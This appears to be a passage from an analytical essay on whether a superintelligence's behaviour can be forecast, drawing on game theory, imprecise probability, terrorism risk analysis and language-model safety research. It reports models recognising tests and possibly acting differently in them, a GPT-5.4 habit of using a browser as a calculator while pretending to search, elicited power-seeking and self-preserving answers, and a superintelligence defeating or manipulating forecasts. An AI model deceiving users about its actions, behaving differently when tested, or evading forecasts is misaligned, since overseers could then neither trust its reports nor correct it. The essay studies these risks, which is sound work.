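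Knowing about causes can help much more. If nothing had influenced both the streetlights and the robot's success, its trips in the dark would be a fair sample of all its trips, and the observer could confidently predict how it would do in the tunnel.

Someone who thinks a superintelligence is predictable could argue that, although the bounds allow the agent to believe almost anything about cases outside the record, a superintelligence would presumably be right about most of them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a proof that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with several stages must have learned an accurate model of its environment. For example, if an agent achieves goals of up to 101 stages at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would, its choices contain enough information to estimate the probability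 of a 50–50 event to within 0.075. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to agents that see only part of their environment.

If the agent's beliefs are true, an observer who knows the truth also knows what the agent believes. The observer doesn't need to have watched a superintelligence drop a stone on Mars to know that it expects the stone to fall. But this only helps when the observer can work out an action's effects, and a superintelligence would often choose actions whose effects people can't work out.

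Richens and colleagues extract the model by giving the agent many different goals and watching what it chooses. That would be a good way to learn what a superintelligence believes, if it were willing to pursue any goal people gave it.

### Preferences and mistakes

So far the observer has been able to see the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues also consider a medical AI that has its own standard of health, which the observer cannot measure. If at least 90% of the patients who recover also count as healthy by the AI's standard, the bounds fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how recovery relates to the AI's standard, both bounds fall to −1.

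Perhaps the observer could work out what the agent wants from what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is impossible without further assumptions. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which says what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. Together these produce its policy π, a complete account of what it does in every state:

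p(R) = π.

For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who wins every chess game may want to win and be good at it, or may want to lose and be so bad at losing that they always play the best move. The second explanation is absurd, but it fits the games as well as the first does.

Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't settle what the agent wants. Suppose a program describes a player who wants to win. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes very little extra code, and the program then attributes the same moves to a player who wants to lose but is very bad at it. Armstrong and Mindermann find other explanations that are about as simple as any can be. The agent might want nothing and follow a fixed rule for each state, or it might want only to do what it does.

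They also conjecture, less convincingly, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than these. People's wants and biases are complicated, but so is their behaviour, and the reasonable explanation might be the shortest way to generate it. Even if it were, simplicity would not distinguish it from its reversed version.

These explanations all predict the same actions while the agent and its environment stay the same, so an observer can ignore the problem until one of them changes. For example, one smoker may enjoy smoking, while another wants to stop but lacks the willpower. They might smoke equally often for years, but if a pill that removes the craving goes on sale, only the one who wants to stop is likely to buy it.

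People distinguish such cases all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people want and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. The definition of a superintelligence provides one such assumption, because an agent that chooses means to its ends extremely well is not one that wants to lose but is bad at losing. But a perfect planner that wanted only to do exactly what it does would behave the same way as one with ordinary goals, so the observer still needs a prior view about which goals are plausible.

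### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Forecasting is easier when the behaviour is rare but the situations are familiar. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a question that has produced only harmless answers may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the question's elicitation probability. It estimates this probability for a few hundred questions and extrapolates to the highest one among many thousands.

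They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). If Q(n) is the score that only one question in n exceeds, the theory of extreme values suggests that, for large n, the scores should roughly follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line. In tests of whether models would reveal how to make dangerous substances, they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also tested whether giving a model a particular job or personality in its instructions would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. In these tests, their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average.

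These results are impressive, given that the behaviour may not have appeared in the test. But Jones and colleagues assume that the test questions and the later ones come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens otherwise. Small differences between the questions can matter a lot. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked the model Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million. The most effective of 25 rewordings raised it to 19%.

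Developers have also checked forecasts of this kind against what happened after release. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older OpenAI model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming each rate would match the previous model's, although they were usually more accurate where the rate had changed substantially.

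Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. A million old conversations would also probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. Both warnings apply strongly to a superintelligence, whose most important actions might be ones no earlier system had the opportunity to take.

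All this work also assumes that a system behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. That assumption becomes less safe as systems get better at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and each company's newest closed model scored higher than its older ones. Recognising a test makes it possible for a system to behave differently in it, though the system may not do so.

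More realistic tests can be harder for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but Williams and colleagues found that their simulated conversations aroused suspicion about as rarely as real ones. Their method needs real conversations to start from, however. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks evaluators test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform. A model that knew this could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the details were.

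## Forecasting an agent that can anticipate the forecast

Unlike a storm, a superintelligence might change its actions in response to a forecast if it can read the forecast or work out what the forecaster will conclude, and if being predictable would put it at a disadvantage.

Matching pennies is the simplest example. Ruth and Sam each put down a penny, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. If the pennies match, Ruth wins a dollar from Sam, and if they differ, Sam wins a dollar from Ruth. Suppose Sam shows heads with probability q. Ruth's average gain is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 if she shows heads, and 1 − 2q if she shows tails. When q is 0.6, she can make an average of 20 cents a round by always showing heads. Only q = 1/2 prevents her from making an average profit, and the same reasoning applies to Ruth's own choices. The game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no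 player could do better by changing theirs alone, is therefore for both players to show heads with probability 1/2.

If a forecaster publishes a 60% probability that Sam will show heads, and Ruth believes it, she will show heads. Sam has also read the forecast, so he will show tails. A forecast of 40% would lead him to show heads. A forecast of 50% gives neither of them a reason to depart from it. That forecast is well defined and may be well calibrated over many rounds, but it doesn't help predict which side Sam will show next.

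It has a better basis than the principle of indifference, though, because it comes from the prizes, not the number of options. If matching heads won Ruth three dollars and the other prizes stayed the same, the two sides would be equally good for her when 3q − (1 − q) = (1 − q) − q, so Sam should show heads only a third of the time. A forecaster who knew the prizes and that both players were following the equilibrium could also predict that Ruth would win about 33 cents a round on average.

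### Two views of an opponent's choices

People have long disagreed about whether such a forecaster should rely on the equilibrium. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, explored what happens to game theory if probabilities are personal degrees of belief. As the philosopher Isaac Levi summarises their position in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, players should assign probabilities to each other's moves and then maximise their expected utility, but no standard of rationality determines which probabilities they should assign. On this view, whether the other players are rational is an empirical question, as is what their goals are. If Sam has shown heads in 70 of the last 100 rounds, Ruth may reasonably expect heads.

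The economist John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that this throws away important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. Sam may have shown all those heads to set a trap. Harsanyi added that game theory can help people form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality.

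A forecaster of superintelligence has only half of Harsanyi's information, because the agent is by definition very good at choosing means to its ends but has no reason to expect the same of people. Playing against Ruth, it would study her habits and choose whichever side beat them, much as Kadane and Larkey recommend. Ruth could protect herself by tossing her penny. If the agent couldn't predict the toss, it would only break even on average, however intelligent it was, and nobody could say which side the agent would show.

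### Rational players who never learn

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that two players can fail to learn to predict each other through repeated play, even if both are perfectly rational. In their version of matching pennies, player B buys player A an ice cream cone if both show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. If the pennies differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes these treats.

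After ten rounds, B seems to be alternating, and A expects tails next. A should then show tails for certain. But if B is good at predicting A, she will foresee this and show heads, so A's prediction will be wrong.

Suppose first that the players care only about the next round. If both choose a side for certain, one of them will lose, and would have chosen differently after predicting the other correctly. So if both predict well, at least one must intend to choose at random. A rational player does this only when the two sides are exactly equally attractive. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, for example, this requires

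0.127 × u(buying a cone) + 0.873 × u(eating chips) = 0.127 × u(drinking a coke) + 0.873 × u(buying a shake),

where u measures how much B likes or dislikes each result. B's tastes could take any values within a range, while the history of play allows only finitely many predictions, so the probability that her tastes satisfy such an equation exactly is zero. In every round, therefore, at least one player predicts badly.

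Foster and Young's theorem extends this to players who plan ahead. It covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and in every equilibrium both players randomize over all their available actions. Before play begins, each player's payoffs are changed once by small random amounts that only that player knows. If the players learn only from each other's actions, then with probability 1 at least one of them never learns to predict, in the sense that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not shrink to zero. The theorem applies to probabilistic forecasts as well as exact ones, because each player forecasts the probabilities with which the opponent intends to act. In the published version, Foster and Young conclude that some predicted probabilities are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

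*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists this result as a proof of the "unpredictability of rational agents", but the theorem establishes less than that. Either player might be the one who fails to learn, so a superintelligence could fail to predict people, or people could fail to predict it. The theorem also doesn't cover outside observers. Foster and Young note that an observer may find regularities in the players' average behaviour, and with some learning rules the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium. Someone who could inspect an agent's program would also have more evidence than its past actions.

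Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved an earlier, more encouraging theorem, that rational players learn to predict each other if each begins by giving some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. But John Nachbar argued that this condition is hard to meet. Suppose each short-sighted player believes that the other is tossing a biased coin, and tries to estimate the bias. One side will almost always look slightly better to each player, who will then choose it with certainty. So neither is tossing a coin, and neither had considered the other's true strategy. A forecaster whose catch-all contains the superintelligence's real strategy would have the same problem.

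### Doing the opposite

Even with no interest in prizes, some agents could defeat a forecaster. Suppose a program F reads any agent's description and predicts which side of a coin the agent will show. Someone can build an agent D that runs F on D's own description and then shows the opposite side. F is wrong about D, however well F is designed.

This is a diagonal argument, named after a construction by the mathematician Georg Cantor. Given any list of endless sequences of heads and tails, one to a row, we can form a new sequence by reading down the diagonal (the first entry of the first row, the second entry of the second row and so on) and switching each entry. The new sequence differs from every row in at least one place, so no list can be complete. D corresponds to the new sequence because it differs from whatever F predicts for it.

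Giving a probability instead of a definite prediction does not always help. Suppose an agent shows heads if the published probability of heads is below 50%, and tails otherwise. A forecast of 49% makes heads certain, so it is wrong by 51 percentage points, and no forecast is wrong by less than 50.

This depends on the agent switching suddenly at 50%. Let r(x) be the probability that it shows heads after reading a forecast of x. If r has no jumps, then r(x) = x for some x, because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side has to meet the diagonal. For example, if r(x) = 0.9 − 0.5x, a forecast of 60% makes heads exactly 60% likely. A forecaster who knew how the agent reacted could publish that figure and be right. But an agent determined to prove forecasters wrong could adopt the sudden switch.

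The agent also has to obtain the prediction before it acts. A forecaster can try to prevent this by keeping the forecast secret or using a method that takes too long for the agent to reproduce. Neither precaution is very reassuring against a superintelligence, which would probably be better at working out forecasts than people would be at hiding them. The diagonal argument shows that F must be wrong about some possible agent, but it gives no reason to think a superintelligence would spend its time contradicting F.

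*Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (Altman, 2026) uses the construction in a supposedly general "Predictor-Impossibility Theorem". Altman considers an infinite list of machines, each of which either accepts or rejects each string in a finite set. For every machine that accepts at least one string, the predictor has to identify the strings the machine rejects. Altman argues that no single procedure can do this for the whole list.

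The argument does not work, because Altman assumes that every machine finishes on every string in its set. A procedure could therefore run each machine on all its strings and record the answers, which would make it the kind of predictor the theorem rules out. The proof also needs the list to include a machine that runs the predictor on itself. If the predictor works by running machines, that machine would have to finish its own run before it could give an answer, so it would never finish, which contradicts the assumption that every machine does. Altman's proposed solution to the P versus NP problem relies on the same theorem, so it does not follow either. Even if the theorem were corrected, one could still assign probabilities to a particular machine's behavior, as one can under Rice's theorem.

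### Forecasting terrorists

American officials have had to decide whether to assign probabilities to the actions of opponents who may respond to the forecasts. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by danger. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes how experts estimated the probability that terrorists would select each target, select each pathogen, acquire it and so on. Analysts then multiplied these probabilities along the branches of an "event tree", a method that engineers use for accidents at nuclear reactors.

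A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the assessment and advised the department not to use it. In its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the committee objected that the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Terrorists watch defensive preparations and pick the attack that best serves their aims, so analysts should work out the choice from those aims. The committee still thought probability was suited to the task.

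Parnell and colleagues, members of the committee, add that the method would have made the attacks of September 11, 2001 look insignificant. Experts would have assigned small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the use of planes, and multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a very small figure. This argument is less convincing than the committee's main objection. Any plan described in enough detail has a small probability, and the total risk is the sum over all the plans. Multiplication is a problem only if analysts judge each plan separately or treat choices as independent when a terrorist would make them together.

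Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt defended the department in a note that DHS (2008) commissioned. They argued that all probabilities are conditional on what people currently know, whether the threat is a terrorist or an earthquake. Analysts can start with present defences and reassess the probabilities when the defences change. Five of the seven experts the department consulted agreed that the approach was useful, and the other two wanted to add other methods.

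Gerald Brown, another member of the committee, and Louis Anthony Cox answered with small examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too difficult. The attacker chooses the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely have no chance of happening. In another example, an attacker who is unsure what will work chooses whichever attack the experts rank as most likely to succeed. The attacker would choose the top-ranked attack even if the experts had ranked the attacks at random.

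Keeping the forecast secret is not always enough, because the attacker may learn something the defender doesn't know. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B has a 60% chance, and the attacker can attempt only one. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can reduce this to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. B looks like the better choice for the attacker, so the defender might defend only against B. But if the attacker can first find out whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't, the probability that it attempts A is 40%, although nothing the defender knows has changed.

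| What the attacker can find out first | Attack A | Attack B | No attack | Expected deaths, defending only against B | Expected deaths, defending against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 0% | 100% | 0% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 0% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 28% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that the attacker prefers A when both would work. Defending against both is better in two of the three cases, and its worst result is much less bad. An attacker with better information may also not attack at all, if it learns that neither attack would succeed.

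Records of past attacks can mislead people too. Brown and Cox imagine that 46% of type A attacks have succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks, so the defender improves protection against type A. But elite attackers made most of the type A attacks, and ordinary attackers made nearly all of the type B attacks. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their type A attacks and 91% of their type B attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% and 10%. Both groups do about twice as well with type B, so the defender would make attackers more successful by driving them from type A to type B.

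In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, a reply to further criticism, Brown and Cox (2011) add that analysts cannot take account of knowledge that only the terrorists have. Analysts cannot use the knowledge itself, but they can allow for the possibility that terrorists have it. Someone who thought the three rows of the table equally likely would give attack A a probability of about 23%. Ezell and von Winterfeldt are right that this credence is coherent, but a defender who used only that figure would ignore how the attacker's information affects the value of each defence, and could easily choose the wrong one.

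### Solving the opponent's problem

David Banks, who was also on the committee, has helped develop a method that makes the probability of an opponent's choice an output. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, start from the forecaster's uncertainty about what the opponent wants, believes and can do. A computer draws many possible opponents from these beliefs and finds the best action for each. If it draws K opponents, the probability of action a is approximately

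π(a) = (number of opponents for whom a is best) / K.

If a certain attack is best for 300 of 1,000 simulated terrorists, its probability is 30%. The forecaster then chooses the defence with the highest expected utility.

The opponent may be analyzing the forecaster in the same way. Banks and colleagues give the example of Daphne and Apollo, who submit sealed bids for a rare book. Daphne has to consider what the book is worth to Apollo and how he decides on a bid. He may bid a fixed fraction of its value, look for an equilibrium, or try to guess her bid. If he tries to guess her bid, she has to estimate what he believes about her. In one calculation, those beliefs make his best bid 90% of what the book is worth to him. Daphne thinks it is worth between $140 and $200 to him, so she expects a bid between $126 and $180.

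In matching pennies, a small mistake about the opponent's reasoning can reverse the best move. Suppose Ruth wins if the pennies match and Sam wins if they differ. If Sam usually shows heads, Ruth should show heads. If Sam foresees this, he should show tails, and if Ruth foresees that, she should too. If Sam has thought one step further, he should go back to heads. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely go beyond the second level of such reasoning except in highly structured games such as chess. That makes people easier to forecast, but there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to stop there. Banks and colleagues suggest that forecasters who run out of information at some level could use a "non-informative" distribution there, which brings back the problem of equal shares.

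The method also needs a list of the opponent's possible actions and a probability for each of its possible goals. For terrorists, intelligence agencies can supply some of both. For a superintelligence limited only by physical law, the method organises the uncertainty about goals without reducing it. But it does show which assumptions a forecast depends on, whereas an expert's direct estimate may hide them.

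Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn have argued that people cannot assign probabilities to their own options while deliberating about them. One reason is that someone offered a bet on their own choice could make whichever choice won the bet. If Levi and Spohn are right, a superintelligence could not assign probabilities to the actions it was still considering, but others could. Similarly, the people deciding whether to build it could not use a probability that they will build it as a reason for or against doing so, but they could still ask how likely each outcome is if they do.

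### When being predictable costs nothing

An agent has a reason to avoid a predicted action only if people's expectations make that action worse than the alternatives. Suppose an agent's best plan is worth 100 when nobody expects it, and its second-best is worth 80. If people who foresaw the best plan could reduce its value to 70, the agent should switch to the second. If they could reduce it only to 95, the agent should keep to its best plan, and a forecaster could publish the prediction without making it false.

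An agent's ability to anticipate a forecast stops being a problem if the agent is so dominant that nobody can interfere with it. If a superintelligence wanted to take Mercury apart and no one could stop it, it would have no reason to hide its intentions. The problem also disappears if the agent never learns of the forecast, or if the forecast affects none of its goals. Forecasters would still need to know the agent's goals and what it can do, but they would not need to guess what it expects them to predict.

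Forecasts are most useful while people can still interfere, which is also when the agent has most to gain from being unpredictable. It might also want people to believe a forecast. For example, if people predict that resisting it would be hopeless, they may give up and so help make the forecast true.

A defender can choose defences that work even if such an agent knows about them. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* includes a proposed model in which terrorists see the government's investments and then choose the most damaging attack available. The government picks the investments that minimise this damage, without having to assign probabilities to the terrorists' choices. If the terrorists want something other than maximum damage, the result can only be better for the government. The government still has to list the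 possible attacks. If a superintelligence's worst possible action would kill everyone whatever defence people chose, this method would give them no reason to prefer one defence to another.

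## Ranges of probability and suspended judgment

A defender who plans for an opponent's worst attack uses no probabilities. Many Bayesians would object that a rational person has a precise credence in every claim, and would defend this with arguments about betting.

### One price for both sides

A Dutch book is a set of bets, like the football bets in the first section, that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone is 60% confident that a superintelligence will dismantle Mercury this century and 50% confident that it won't. A bookmaker can sell them a bet on each outcome, paying 1 unit if it wins.

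| Bet | Mercury dismantled | Mercury left alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Dismantled", bought for 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| "Left alone", bought for 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If the two prices added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy both bets instead, so only prices that add up to exactly 1 avoid a guaranteed loss.

The argument assumes that you will buy or sell a bet at the same price, whoever the customer is. That is a poor policy if the customer is the superintelligence. Suppose your price for the "dismantled" bet is 0.6. The superintelligence can buy the bet from you and dismantle Mercury, for a profit of 0.4, or sell you the bet and leave Mercury alone, for a profit of 0.6. Whatever single price you post, a customer who controls the outcome can make at least 0.5.

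The natural defence against better-informed bettors is to sell bets for more than you would pay for them, as dealers in financial markets do with what they trade. Suppose a dealer thinks an event is 50% likely and trades a bet that pays $1 if it happens. One customer in five already knows whether it will happen, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, about six customers in ten will want to buy, and otherwise about four in ten will. A customer's wish to buy therefore raises the dealer's probability to 60%, and a wish to sell lowers it to 40%. The dealer breaks even on average by selling at $0.60 and buying at $0.40. If every customer knew the answer, the dealer would have to sell at $1 and buy at $0.

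Yudkowsky answers that someone with a gap between their prices will turn down combinations of bets that are sure to make money. He thinks people who rely on the gap assume they will meet agents who offer them losing bets but none nice enough to take the other side. He grants that no real agent has the computing power to be an ideal Bayesian, but he holds that anyone who departs from the rules loses something.

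The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses the philosopher Adam Elga's example of how someone who uses a range of probabilities can miss a certain gain. The example has two bets on a coin whose bias is unknown. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Someone who thinks the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1 may refuse each bet, although accepting both would make 5 for certain. Elga argued that no decision rule for ranges of probability could rule out refusing both. Other philosophers found one that does, and he acknowledged it in an erratum.

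Yudkowsky is right that refusing both bets is a mistake if you know that both are coming. But you don't need a precise credence to see this, because the two bets together make 5 however likely heads is. A world with a superintelligence also seems more likely to contain a better-informed counterparty than a generous one. The dealer's gap doesn't show that beliefs should be ranges, either. The dealer had a precise credence of 50% and changed the price because someone's wish to trade was evidence. The betting arguments show that a price you would offer to anyone is a poor measure of what you believe, but they don't settle whether a belief should be a single number.

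### Sets of distributions

Imprecise probability represents a belief by a set of probability distributions. It may help to think of the set as a committee whose members each have precise opinions. The lower probability of X is the smallest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest, so

upper P(X) = 1 − lower P(not X).

New evidence updates each probability function in the set by Bayes's theorem. The set contains more information than the ranges do. For example, heads and tails can each have a range from 0 to 1, even though every function in the set gives them probabilities that add up to 1.

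Defenders of ranges point out that a precise forecaster gives the same 50% probability of heads to a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and to an untested coin. Precise Bayesians reply that the two credences differ in how easily new evidence changes them, since one more toss should hardly affect the credence for the tested coin. This reply works fairly well for coins, but it doesn't help us choose an initial probability in stranger cases. Elga imagines someone pulling a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asks how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Forecasters of a superintelligence's actions face a similar difficulty.

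Ranges also arise from precise judgments. If an agent is 70% likely to want the Earth's matter and 60% likely to be able to take it, the probability of both is anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how the two are related.

### Choosing when the order changes

Suppose people believe that a superintelligence will get its raw material from either the Earth or the asteroids, and that the probability p that it will choose the Earth is between 0.3 and 0.8. They have to decide now where to live. Living on the Earth is worth 100 if the superintelligence uses the asteroids and nothing if it uses the Earth. These values are reversed for living on the asteroids. Mars is safe but unpleasant and worth 45, and a floating city on Venus is safe and worth 25.

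| Option | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the Earth | 70 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Move to the asteroids | 30 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Move to Mars | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Move to Venus | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Maximin expected utility picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which is Mars. Isaac Levi's rule of E-admissibility permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. It permits the Earth and the asteroids but not Mars, because one of those two is always worth at least 50. Maximality excludes an option only if a single other option is better under every distribution. It excludes Venus, which is always worse than Mars, and permits the other three.

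So maximin requires choosing Mars, which E-admissibility forbids and maximality allows. The rules disagree less if people can toss a fair coin to choose between the Earth and the asteroids. Tossing the coin is worth 50 on average whatever p is. That beats Mars under every distribution, so all three rules then reject Mars.

Any range entirely above 0.5 would also end the disagreement, because all the rules would then choose the asteroids. A forecaster could therefore end it by showing that p is between 0.55 and 0.95, but not by showing that p is between 0.45 and 0.55, even though the second range is narrower.

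Maximin has some support from how people choose. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite, so no single distribution fits both. Maximin fits both because it compares worst-case probabilities, which are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* by Al-Najjar and Weinstein offers a rival explanation, that people suspect whoever offers such a bet of having an advantage, a suspicion that would be reasonable against a superintelligence.

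### When evidence widens the range

The main technical objection to ranges is that learning something can make a precise belief vague. Philosophers call this dilation. Suppose a superintelligence tosses a fair coin out of your sight and tells you how it landed. It either tells the truth or says the opposite, and you have no idea which, so your range for its honesty runs from 0 to 1. Before it speaks, your probability of heads is exactly 1/2. If a committee member thinks the agent is honest with probability h, regardless of how the coin lands, then

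P(heads | it says "heads") = ½h / (½h + ½(1 − h)) = h.

The members' values of h run from 0 to 1, so after a report of "heads", your probability of heads does too. A report of "tails" has the same effect. Roger White used a case with this structure to argue that ranges are irrational. In such a case, you hold a precise belief before the report even though you know that either report will make it completely vague.

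Defenders usually reply that each committee member has reasoned correctly. The report is irrelevant only if the agent is exactly 50% likely to be honest, and someone who stays at 1/2 is in effect assuming that. Defenders also point out that "heads" and "tails" leave the committee in different states, even though the range is the same in both cases. This answers the charge of irrationality fairly well, but a practical problem remains. At a price of 0.45, a bet on heads has an expected gain of 0.05 before the report. Afterwards, its worst case is a loss of 0.45, so you would reject it under maximin. You would therefore pay not to hear the report, whereas a precise Bayesian never expects free information to make a decision worse.

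### DiGiovanni's case against best guesses

In *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that some beliefs should be indeterminate. He considers whether pausing AI development would make a catastrophe less likely. A pause could give safety researchers more time, or it could restrain careful developers while reckless ones caught up. After much thought, someone might find neither case stronger without finding them equally strong.

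A small piece of evidence can show the difference between exact balance and having no clue. Suppose an open letter in favour of a pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. If the two cases had been exactly balanced, the new signatures would tip the balance. DiGiovanni thinks they need not, because someone who has no clue which case is stronger can still have no clue after seeing a little more evidence. He uses maximality to exclude options where he can, and would choose among the rest on other grounds, such as a duty not to cause harm.

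*3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) extends the argument to unawareness. People can describe an outcome such as "a misaligned superintelligence takes over" only coarsely. The superintelligence might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of what it could have taken. One distribution gives these cases 80% and 20%, and another gives them 20% and 80%. If the first case is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, a takeover has an expected value of 0.2 under the first distribution and 0.8 under the second, and DiGiovanni sees no reason to prefer either figure. The catch-all adds to the difficulty, because the possibilities that occur to people are a biased sample. People may notice the ones they find interesting, or the ones that make action look worthwhile.

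DiGiovanni's worked example is research on keeping possibly misaligned AI systems under control. He estimates that it could lower the probability of a takeover followed by space colonisation by as much as two percentage points or raise it by as much as one. He says that these figures are deliberately arbitrary, to reflect his view that nobody can justify a narrower range. The research is better than doing nothing under some probability distributions in this range and worse under others. He concludes that equal concern for everyone affected, however distant, gives no reason to prefer either the research or doing nothing.

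*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists the published objections and answers them. Nate Soares argues that every decision is a kind of bet, so people have to settle on a probability when they act. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to think one option has better consequences. That seems right, since a person can pick a road at a junction without believing it is the shorter one.

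Johan Gustafsson objects that people who cannot rank their options will lose money. Suppose you own A plus a dollar, and you cannot rank B against either A alone or A plus a dollar. You might swap A plus a dollar for B, then swap B for A alone, and end up a dollar poorer. DiGiovanni rejects the objection's assumption that each choice must ignore the earlier ones. Someone who remembers starting with the extra dollar can refuse the second swap.

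Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill accept some imprecision but deny that it is so severe. They don't think any reasonable set of probability distributions includes one on which spending $100 to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives on average. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how often such efforts could backfire. Gregory Lewis points to geopolitical forecasters, whose precise estimates do better than chance. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence of such skill in forecasting the far future.

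MacAskill and Soares have each suggested that unknown considerations cancel out, because people have no idea which way they point. One defender of best guesses compares these considerations to two hidden piles of objects on a scale. You would be surprised if the piles balanced exactly, but you have no reason to expect the scale to tip left rather than right. This is convincing for the piles, because swapping the labels "left" and "right" would change nothing you know. Building a superintelligence differs from not building one in many known ways, so that choice lacks this symmetry.

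The same defender objects that DiGiovanni's argument would rule out ordinary decisions too, because a sandwich could also have dangers nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni answers that people understand how eating works and have eaten many sandwiches safely. The defender is right that neither fact strictly limits unknown dangers, so the difference is one of degree. But it is large enough to matter, because every sensible distribution favours eating the sandwich, while sensible distributions give conflicting answers about a superintelligence.

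DiGiovanni's conclusion is also limited in scope, because it depends on counting every consequence in the universe. He accepts that maximality gives clear answers about avoiding a terrible injury. Someone who asks only whether any humans will be alive in a century has far less to weigh, and their range of probabilities might fall entirely on one side of the probability at which their decision would change.

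### A world too large for its predictor

Like the players in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, Bayesians in general can be sure of learning to predict only if the truth, or something equivalent, is among the hypotheses they started with. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows what can happen otherwise. A forecaster assumes that a coin has some fixed bias, with all biases equally likely, and so gives the next toss a probability of heads of

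(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

The coin in fact lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on. After seven tosses the forecaster gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next eight tosses are all tails. The forecasts never settle, because the forecaster's hypotheses did not include one in which the runs keep doubling.

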